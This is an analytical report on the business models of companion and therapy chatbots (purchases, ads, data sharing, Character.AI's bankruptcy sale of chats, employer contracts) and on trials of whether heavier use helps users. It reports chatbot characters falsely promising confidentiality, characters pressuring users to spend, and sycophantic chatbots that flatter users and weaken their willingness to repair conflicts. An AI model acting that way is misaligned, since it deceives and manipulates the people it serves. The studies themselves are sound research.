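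### An adult who knows what he is buying

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a man of 24, chose an app called Kindroid because it could make explicit images that Replika and Nomi couldn't. Another participant, who is autistic, talked with an autistic character and considered it well worth $40. Nothing in either account suggests exploitation. Selling romance to a willing adult is no more wrong in itself than selling a romance novel.

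A sale to a lonely user becomes exploitative when the company uses the user's attachment to sell them things they wouldn't otherwise choose. Loneliness alone doesn't make the sale exploitative. Lonely people also pay for pub lunches and dance classes, and few people would call that exploitation.

A buyer of role-play has agreed to a fiction in which the character has feelings, but not necessarily to the company using those feelings to sell him things. A character's thanks for a dress he decided to buy are part of the story, but if she sulks until he buys it, he is under pressure to spend real money. The line isn't always clear, and Rauh and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about whether a character's thanks after a purchase counted as manipulation. Some buyers may even want a demanding character. An app could ask about that in its settings and still prevent her from demanding anything that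 costs money.

Outright deception is easier to judge. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney's office alleged that NGL, an anonymous messaging app, used fake messages to push people towards its paid version. NGL's users thought real people had written to them. Someone who buys role-play knows the character is artificial, but may not know that "I miss you" was an automatic email to inactive customers.

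The timing of an offer also matters. Suppose a company shows the same $70 yearly plan to half its users in a menu and to the other half in the middle of an erotic scene, then offers all buyers a full refund a week later. If a much larger share of buyers in the second group take the refund, the timing led people to buy something they didn't want on reflection. If the refund rates are similar, the interruption was annoying but probably not exploitative.

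The buyer's position also weakens over time. A new user can compare the price with those of rival apps, but after three years with the same character, he has to weigh it against losing her. The company can then charge more or offer less, as Replika's yearly subscribers learned in February 2023. Advance notice and automatic refunds would have returned their money but would not have restored the relationship.

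Credits also make spending hard to predict, even for a well-informed buyer. At 2 cents a message, 30 messages a day cost $18 a month and 300 cost $180. An app could let him set a monthly limit before he starts and refuse to raise it in the middle of a conversation, losing only the sales he had already decided against.

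## Advertising and the sale of conversation data

Fewer than 5 percent of people who use companion apps buy a subscription, according to an estimate from Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of ad space (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). Companies can still make money from the rest through three different practices, all of which people tend to call "selling your data".

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she hasn't slept properly since her divorce. The company could show her a mattress ad below the chatbot's reply. It could give Facebook her email address and tell it that she has asked about therapy, so that Facebook can find more customers like her. Or it could store the conversation for five years and sell it with the rest of the business.

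Showing ads rewards the company for the time users spend in the app, because more messages leave room for more ads. Sharing users' details to find new customers rewards the company for getting users to disclose things, preferably before they have paid. Selling conversation data rewards it for keeping records, and is the only one of the three practices that necessarily gives another company the conversation itself.

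### Ads inside the conversation

When advertisers pay for each ad shown, longer conversations are profitable only if the ads earn more than the extra computing costs. Character.AI's ads apparently didn't, since their revenue in August 2026 covered only about 36 percent of an average month's computing bill. Unless the heaviest users saw far more ads per message than everyone else, each extra hour of free conversation lost money. Advertising would reward the company for longer conversations only if computing became much cheaper or advertisers paid much more.

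Advertisers can also pay by the click or the purchase. An app paid this way earns most when the conversation turns to things people buy, so asking the sleepless woman about her mattress would earn it more than asking about her divorce. No published evidence shows that a companion app steers conversations like this.

Even a tiny app can now run ads without a sales team. Kontext, which chooses ads to fit a conversation, raised $10 million in April 2025, and the ad exchange PubMatic began selling space through it that December. But ads within conversations are still a small business. Rijo cites a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that more than 80 percent of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 will go to ads next to AI content, outside the chat.

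### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, and the test began on February 9. Labeled ads appeared below replies for adults using the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. More expensive plans had no ads. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. Advertisers would learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but wouldn't see anyone's conversations.

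Because of the mental health exclusion, OpenAI earns no ad money directly from prolonging a conversation about depression. But the exclusion works only if the software detects the subject. A message about suicide is easy to classify, but someone who asks for a cheap wine recommendation every night at 11 may need help just as much, and the software could classify that conversation as shopping.

The exclusion also concerns where an ad appears, which is separate from how OpenAI chooses it. OpenAI said it would match ads to the current topic and, for users who allow personalization, to past chats. To check whether sensitive conversations affect later ads, researchers could use one group of accounts to discuss loneliness for a week and another to discuss gardening, then use both to ask for help planning a holiday. If the first group received more ads for dating services, that would suggest the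 conversations about loneliness had affected which ads were chosen.

OpenAI also said that it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In a New York Times essay, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI as the test began, expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because advertising would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. Anthropic, a competitor, mocked ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials. In one, a man asks a therapist-like chatbot how to talk to his mother, and it ends up promoting a dating site for meeting older women. Sam Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers.

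Altman's objection is fair as far as the launch rules go. Hitzig's criticism is harder to answer, because the principle on time spent doesn't cover how often people use ChatGPT. The goal in the internal memo of October 2025 was for daily users, not hours. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day sees more ads than someone who opens it for ten minutes once a week. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about time and still prefer a version of the chatbot that people find hard to go a day without using.

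### BetterHelp, Cerebral and the search for new customers

A therapy platform can use its customers' data to advertise even if it never shows them an ad. It uploads their email addresses to a social network, which matches them to its own users and then looks for similar people. Companies often hash, or scramble, the addresses first, but the network can hash its own list the same way and compare the results. Another method is a tracking pixel, a piece of code on the company's website that reports visitors' actions to the network.

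The FTC brought cases against two mental health companies over such sharing. Cerebral, the second, sold online therapy and psychiatric prescriptions by subscription.

| | BetterHelp (2023) | Cerebral (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What it shared | Email and IP addresses, and answers to a health questionnaire | Details of nearly 3.2 million people, including names, medical and prescription histories, and insurance |
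| With whom | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others |
| What it had promised | To keep health information private except for limited purposes such as counseling | "Safe, secure, and discreet" care |
| What it paid | $7.8 million | $5.1 million in refunds and a $2 million penalty |
| What the order bans | Sharing health data for advertising | Using or sharing health data for most advertising |

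BetterHelp collected much of this information before people signed up, through a questionnaire that asked whether they were depressed, had thoughts of suicide or had been in therapy before. According to the FTC, BetterHelp told Facebook which people had previously been in therapy so that Facebook could find others like them. This brought in tens of thousands of new paying users. At $80 a week each, 20,000 users would have covered the $7.8 million settlement in about five weeks, though part of that money would have gone to therapists. The ban probably cost BetterHelp more than the settlement, because it ended a cheap way of finding customers.

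BetterHelp didn't admit wrongdoing. It called its practices standard for the industry and said it had never shared what clients told their therapists or taken money for information about them. These denials are compatible with the FTC's account, because BetterHelp profited by making its own advertising more effective. This rewarded the company for getting people to disclose information on a sign-up form, but gave it no direct reason to make the therapy itself longer or more intimate.

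It is also unclear whether marketing influenced BetterHelp's questionnaire, because a question about past therapy helps both to match a client with a therapist and to target ads. Comparing the versions from before and after the order would help. If the company dropped questions once it could no longer use the answers for advertising, therapists probably hadn't needed them.

The total of Cerebral's settlement is a poor measure of what the company paid for sharing data, because $5.1 million of it was refunds to customers affected by its cancellation practices. The FTC also set a $10 million civil penalty but suspended all but $2 million because Cerebral couldn't pay the full amount. That $2 million comes to about 63 cents for each person whose data Cerebral shared. The company had also mailed promotional postcards, without envelopes, to more than 6,000 patients, and the wording appeared to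 reveal their treatment to anyone who saw the mail.

### Character.AI's archive

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, its users' conversations became one of the assets it could sell. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. It had reasons to keep them besides a future sale, since users want to reread old chats and moderators need evidence when someone appears to be in danger. Records kept for safety can also be sold. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that the material on offer included the risk scores Character.AI had given to flagged users.

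In its privacy policy, Character.AI told users that it didn't sell personal information "for monetary consideration". The policy allowed the company to transfer that information if the business was sold, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It pointed out that Character.AI had updated the policy on July 1, while already looking for a buyer.

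*What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test, published in January 2026, in which the Consumer Federation of America asked the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters whether the conversation was confidential. All five said it was, and one promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". Five characters are a small sample, but because they were the most popular, many people may have received the same assurance. The characters may well have been imitating real therapists, who tell clients that sessions are confidential. The promise would have encouraged people to confide in the chatbot whether or not anyone at the company intended it to.

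The federation sent these results to the bankruptcy judge with a letter dated November 12. In it, Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, warned that data brokers, advertising companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the chats. He argued that the conversations had become part of Character.AI's models and cited precedent for making companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, but the letter didn't ask for any particular order.

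*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes two precedents for requiring a company to destroy models built on user data. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo program had collected from children under 13. An order against the photo app Everalbum did the same for models built on biometric data. Applying this remedy to Character.AI would be much more drastic because the app runs on its models.

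### Who gets the chats

On October 14, two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a reservation of rights, which let the states object later. The attorneys general set nine conditions, but the company's draft sale contract contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

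On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder for the app, the models and the chats. The buyer, set up in Delaware the day before, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the signed contract, which required a court order letting the chats move without asking users again and protecting the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after that. The deal also included advertising data, so the new owner could in principle use what people had confided to choose their ads.

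The states' coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, formally objected on November 20. It pointed out that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. It asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale.

At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon declined to require a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. The court later ordered the appointment after all, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). In his latest decision on the sale, on November 24, Shannon let the $10 million bid open the auction on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

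Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with its bid of just over $32 million, but Shannon has yet to approve the sale. Disney, which won a separate $20 million license to some of Character.AI's technology, won't get the chat histories.

The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, a little over $1 for each US account. It is impossible to tell how much of the bid is for the conversations, because it also pays for a brand, a set of models and a working app with subscribers and advertisers.

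The company met one of the main objections when it announced on December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. This protects only minors whom the company can identify. The account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be sold, and it is unclear what happens to chats that a 19-year-old user wrote at 15. Excluding an account also doesn't remove its conversations from a model already trained on them.

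Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says it is moving the chats so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This is a real benefit, as the distress of Replika's users in 2023 showed, and deleting everything would hurt the people most attached to their characters. But it doesn't justify transferring the chats of people who have left. Even if all of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were American adults, about 7 million of the remaining 19 million US accounts would be idle in any given month.

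Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in before their data is transferred. The court could let the buyer take over each account once its owner logs in and agrees, and order the remaining accounts deleted after a year. A buyer that only wants to run the app would lose little under this rule. If Smirks and Pangs refused these terms, that would suggest it values the old conversations even without the users who wrote them.

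## Whether longer use leaves people better or worse off

Most ways to earn money from an emotional support app give its maker some reason to keep users talking, returning or subscribed. This is harmful only if what keeps people there is bad for them, which is the fourth premise of the argument about payment. If using a chatbot more made people less lonely, a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations would be helping them.

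Testing whether longer use helps or harms people requires an experiment, because people choose how much they talk to a chatbot. A woman who has just lost her job may feel terrible and talk to a chatbot for two hours a night, even though the chatbot didn't cause her distress. Researchers have randomly assigned people to get a chatbot or give one up, and have randomly varied how the chatbot behaves. The most direct test would randomly vary how long people talk to the same chatbot, but none of the trials below did this.

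### The heaviest users in OpenAI's trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. No group went without a chatbot, and participants chose how much longer than five minutes to talk.

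Participants who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the trial. For example, a partner moving out in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

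Even the heavy users in the trial also didn't talk for very long. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes. Active users of Character.AI average about two hours a day.

The randomized comparisons are less alarming. The engaging voice raised use by about 40 percent, to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But after adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. The difference in loneliness was only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

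But if an engaging voice hurts people by getting them to talk longer, adjusting for time spent talking removes that harm from the comparison. Comparing the groups without that adjustment would test the premise better.

For a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 users and used software to search over 3 million conversations for emotional content. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of that content. Averages can therefore hide large effects on a few users. If a new version made one user in 100 lonelier by 10 points on a 100-point scale and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.1 points, which a trial of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss.

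### Taking ChatGPT away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the services and checked for cheating.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for longer. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General mood didn't measurably change.

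About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A chatbot can apparently make people a little lonelier even when they use it for practical tasks rather than company.

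There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who managed the full two weeks earned $80, compared with $5.71 for the single day. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, although correcting for this gave similar results. Surprisingly, the benefit also lasted. ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups after the break, so lower use can't easily explain why the two-week group was still less lonely. Perhaps people had got back into the habit of asking each other for help. They may also have been pleased with themselves for keeping a difficult promise, since they reported feeling more competent.

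The trial found little evidence that each extra minute of use does harm. People who used AI the most each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, although people who had held an account for longer did gain more. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which covers apps that people use for company, reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. That fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation, but people with fewer friends are also more likely to keep up a relationship with a chatbot.

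### Relief that lasts an evening

The best experiments in favor of companion apps come from a team led by Julian De Freitas, who also led the farewell experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after:

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
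| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion did about as well as the human. But the human was a stranger from the same online pool of paid participants, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were also small, with 37 to 58 people each, and the drop for YouTube could be due to chance.

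In a second, week-long experiment, one group talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 676 people who finished, those with the companion were roughly 5 points less lonely after a chat than the control group.

The relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Loneliness before a chat averaged 36.6 over the week, no lower than in the control group, and the difference between the groups didn't grow from day to day. Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger interviewed about the research, calls the benefit "momentary relief from loneliness".

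In this experiment, people's loneliness fell by about 0.8 points more for every ten extra messages they sent. This is also a correlation, though in the opposite direction to the one in OpenAI's trial, and people who were enjoying the chat may simply have written more.

Guingrich and Graziano looked for effects over a longer period by having 183 people either chat with a companion every day for 21 days or play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

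Chatbots built for treatment have done better. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed one called Therabot and trained it on model therapy dialogues written by experts. They gave it to 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The Therabot group was still doing better at eight weeks.

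The difference of 3.5 points is large, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, with no attention and nothing to do. Some of the benefit may have come from having any daily activity. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* recommends testing Therabot against an active alternative. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, which an app with a million users might not have anyone to do.

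Older therapy chatbots have a similar record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found that depression consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed.

Therabot's users got these results with about six hours of use in total, or around 15 minutes on each day they opened it. A company with similar results would have no medical reason to aim for two hours of use a day.

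### Wanting it more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but someone can pick up their phone for the fiftieth time in a day without enjoying it. Engagement mostly measures wanting, which is close to the pull to keep talking in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same open model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship. The warmer versions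 joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the colder ones were formal.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Every week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which was the main measure of wanting.

At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the sessions, and did so faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health after the month was no better than that of people who had talked to a cold one.

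A company that ran a one-day A/B test would therefore have seen more than twice the advantage that remained after a month. Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that peak, so the company would also have had a reason to add some warmth.

The evidence of dependence is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem. Kirk and colleagues report that 23 percent of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, but about a quarter would have shown that pattern if their ratings had drifted up or down at random. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more developed the pattern. When the conversations were also about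 emotional subjects rather than politics, one more developed it for every 11 people. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and being sorry to say goodbye isn't necessarily a sign of dependence.

People assigned to talk about emotional subjects finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional group did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. So a month of emotional conversations probably did no harm, but it didn't help either.

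### Advice that people prefer

Agreeing with users can also make a chatbot more appealing without making it more helpful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had made sycophantic for some of them. After one conversation, the people given the sycophantic chatbot were surer that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more.

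Some of them may have been right and had nothing to apologize for. Cheng and colleagues therefore also gave 804 people written dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person described to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their contact with other people, although they spent just as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

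Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary conversations would probably have smaller effects. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels. About 55 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those participants tended to choose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to think it gave the most useful advice.

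The appeal of agreement didn't fade in this trial. People felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial that feeling declined. A longer A/B test might therefore reveal that a chatbot is too affectionate, but one that is too agreeable might still do well.

People may follow a chatbot's advice without being better off for it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had asked for advice reported following it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. People were somewhat more likely to follow the advice, and felt somewhat better later, when the chatbot knew personal details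 about them.

Five of these studies recorded both how much people liked or wanted a chatbot and how they fared:

| Study | Comparison | Appeal | How people fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot, four weeks | 7 points more engaging out of 100; 6 points more interest in future AI companionship | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeable chatbot or not, one conversation | Rated 9% higher in quality; more willing to use it again | 10% less willing to repair the conflict |
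| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral chatbot, three weeks | Felt more understood; found the conversations more helpful | 0.19 points less satisfied with social contact, on a 7-point scale |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Caring companion or formal assistant, 15 minutes | Felt heard: 71 against 25 out of 100 | Loneliness fell by 8.7 points against 2.1 |
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot or a waiting list, four weeks | Satisfaction of 5.3 out of 7 | PHQ-9 score fell by 3.5 points more |

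Appeal and benefit went together in the last two studies but not in the first three. Timing explains part of the difference. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after the chat, and Kirk and colleagues' participants also felt slightly better with a warm chatbot at that point. The comparison group matters too, because almost any decent chatbot may help more than a place on a waiting list.

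The first three studies are closer to the choice a company faces when it has two working versions and wants to know which one people prefer. In those studies, the preferred version was no better for people, or slightly worse. This is good evidence for the premise as it applies to warmth and agreement, though the average harm was small. It doesn't show that long conversations are harmful in themselves.

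### Three hours a day

A housebound man of 70 might talk to a companion app for three hours every day and feel better for it. None of these trials tested nearly that much use, so we can't infer much about him from their averages.

Much depends on what the app replaces. Zhao and colleagues' participants seem to have become less lonely partly because they spent more time with other people. The app is probably good for this man if he has nobody to see and would otherwise spend the three hours watching television, but it may not be if it has replaced a daily phone call with his daughter.

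He is probably right that he feels better after a chat. What he can't easily notice is whether he feels worse than he used to before one. Suppose he scores his loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation:

| | Before | After | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| June, if nothing has changed | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| June, if he is less lonely | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| June, if he is lonelier | 75 | 45 | 30 |

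The app provides the most relief in the last row, where he is worst off. A company that asked users "Do you feel better now?" after every conversation would therefore get its most positive answers from people who were becoming worse off. The score before each chat is a better measure of how he is doing over time. If it stays at 60 or falls, using the app for three hours a day is no reason to call him dependent. If it rises, the app may be the cause, but so may his failing eyesight or a friend's death.

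### The user who gets better and leaves

A woman might start using a self-help chatbot with a PHQ-9 depression score of 16, then delete the app eight weeks later, when her score is 6. Her leaving would count as a failure on engagement measures, even though her symptoms had improved.

The Therabot trial makes such a recovery plausible. The researchers reminded people to use the chatbot every day for the first four weeks and then stopped, and the benefit was still there four weeks later. But the waiting list group improved as well, so a company can't assume its app helped everyone who leaves feeling better. To measure the app's effect, it has to compare versions and include the people who have left.

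Suppose it gives two versions to 1,000 people each:

| After eight weeks | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the app | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, recovered | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped using the app | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, recovered | 200 | 400 |
| Recovered in total | 300 | 500 |

Version A retains more users, but version B helps 200 more people. The company would learn very little about that difference by surveying only current users, because 100 current users of each version have recovered. The 200 additional people B helped no longer open the app.

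### Telling dependence from benefit

Companion app makers could use Zhao and colleagues' method and ask randomly chosen regular users to stop for a month. If the app was helping them, they should feel worse throughout the month. If they were dependent on it, they might feel worse for the first week and then recover, perhaps ending up better off than people who never stopped. A three-day break would be too short to distinguish the two, because users would feel worse at first in either case.

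Even a month away from the app might not be long enough for someone who had talked to the same character for years, since Replika's users reacted to losing theirs with something like grief. Cutting off a suicidal user for an experiment would also be wrong, so a safer version would leave such users out and let everyone else return whenever they liked. Researchers could also learn from how many came back early and how they felt when they did.

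A company could test whether longer use is harmful by varying how much people can use its app. Many apps already limit free messages. One of them could randomly give some new users 30 messages a day and others 70, then ask them six months later about their loneliness and their contact with other people. If the group with 70 messages wrote more and was no lonelier, the extra use was probably harmless for the average user. The company would need to look separately at the heaviest users and at those who started out most isolated, since the average might not show harm to a few people.

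A six-month trial would be much longer than any described here. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, but they chose how much to use AI. An experiment of that length would have to reach people outside the app, by email or phone, because many would have stopped using it by the end. Participants should also answer the same questions again some months after leaving the app, since someone who felt well enough to delete it may later become depressed again.

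## Employer and insurer contracts

An employer that pays an app company a fixed fee keeps paying after a user recovers and deletes the app, unlike a subscriber who cancels. Whether this benefits the user depends on the contract, because an app company that earns nothing from her conversations may also have little reason to help her start one.

There are four main types of contract:

- **Per-member fee.** The buyer pays a fixed amount for each person covered.
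- **Fee per active user.** The buyer pays only for people who use the service during a month or year. The contract has to define use, which could mean attending an appointment or just opening the app.
- **Fee per session.** The buyer pays for each appointment.
- **Savings guarantee.** The vendor returns some of its fee if the buyer's health costs don't fall by an agreed amount. Vendors usually add this to one of the other types.

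According to Talkspace's *Form 10-K* for 2024, insurers pay the company a set rate per session, while employers, colleges and governments pay per member, per use or through a fixed monthly fee.

Even a session can be hard to define. According to a flyer that seems to date from 2021, members of the insurer Harvard Pilgrim had the same share of the cost for a week of unlimited messaging on Talkspace as for one 45-minute appointment. If the insurer paid Talkspace on the same basis, a client who wrote one message a week for ten weeks brought in ten times as much revenue as one who wrote 100 messages in a single week.

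### An employer with 10,000 staff

Suppose an employer has 10,000 employees and 500 of them see a therapist through the benefit four times a year. The employer would pay $240,000 a year under any of three contracts: $2 a month per employee, $480 a year per active user, or $120 per session. The vendor pays its therapists $80 a session, or $160,000 in total, and has $80,000 left.

These prices are invented, but $2 a month is realistic. Thrive charges about £2.22. Teladoc Health (2026), which owns BetterHelp, took in an average of $1.31 a month per US member of its main business in the second quarter of 2026, for medical and mental health services combined.

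The vendor's profit under the three contracts changes with how people use the benefit:

| What happens during the year | $2 a month per employee | $480 per active user | $120 per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people have four sessions each | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 1,000 people have four sessions each | −$80,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 500 people have eight sessions each | −$80,000 | −$80,000 | $160,000 |
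| 250 people have four sessions each, and 250 use only a chatbot | About $159,000 | About $159,000 | About $39,000 |

(The last row assumes that the chatbot costs $5 a year per user, and that talking to it makes someone an active user but doesn't count as a session.)

A vendor paid per member loses money if the benefit becomes popular. A vendor paid per active user has an incentive to get many people to try the benefit but few to use it often. Moving half the clients from therapists to a chatbot doubles the vendor's profit under either contract, but halves it if the vendor charges per session.

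Very low use is risky even for a vendor with a per-member contract. If only 2 percent of employees see a therapist, the vendor's profit rises to $176,000 a year, but the employer has paid $1,200 per user and may not renew. Suppose 10 percent of customers normally leave each year, making each worth $800,000 to the vendor over time. Low use is then more profitable only if fewer than 22 percent of low-use customers leave each year. The vendor probably does best when use is just high enough to look respectable in the annual report.

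### What the buyer sees

Vanderbilt University buys its staff up to 12 free sessions a year from Lyra, one of the largest providers of mental health benefits to US employers. Lyra gives the university a dashboard of combined results. Johnson's teaching case *Lyra Health* (2025) lists the figures for 2023: 6.1 percent of eligible people used the care, users rated it 4.7 out of 5, and 82 percent of clients improved or recovered. An employer can add its own figures for medical claims and days absent.

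The dashboard can't show whether the 82 percent would have improved without the app, as the waiting list group did in the Therabot trial. It also leaves out anyone who looked at the app, found it useless and told nobody.

The measure an employer uses to judge a vendor could affect how the vendor's chatbot behaves. If the employer looks at enrolment, the vendor will send reminders to sign up, which are mostly harmless. If it looks at monthly use, the vendor can add a daily mood check, so that someone who taps a smiley face counts the same as someone who talks through a panic attack. If it looks at satisfaction, the vendor may ask for ratings just after a pleasant conversation, when high scores are easiest to get, and may make the chatbot more agreeable, since people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

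Measures of cost are riskier. A chatbot that suggests two weeks of breathing exercises before offering a therapist saves the price of an appointment. Waiting is sensible for someone with a stressful deadline, but bad for someone whose depression is getting worse. If the employer counts days absent, the chatbot might encourage a burned-out employee to go back on Monday when she needs another month. A vendor that charges per session has the opposite incentive, to send people with ordinary worries to a therapist.

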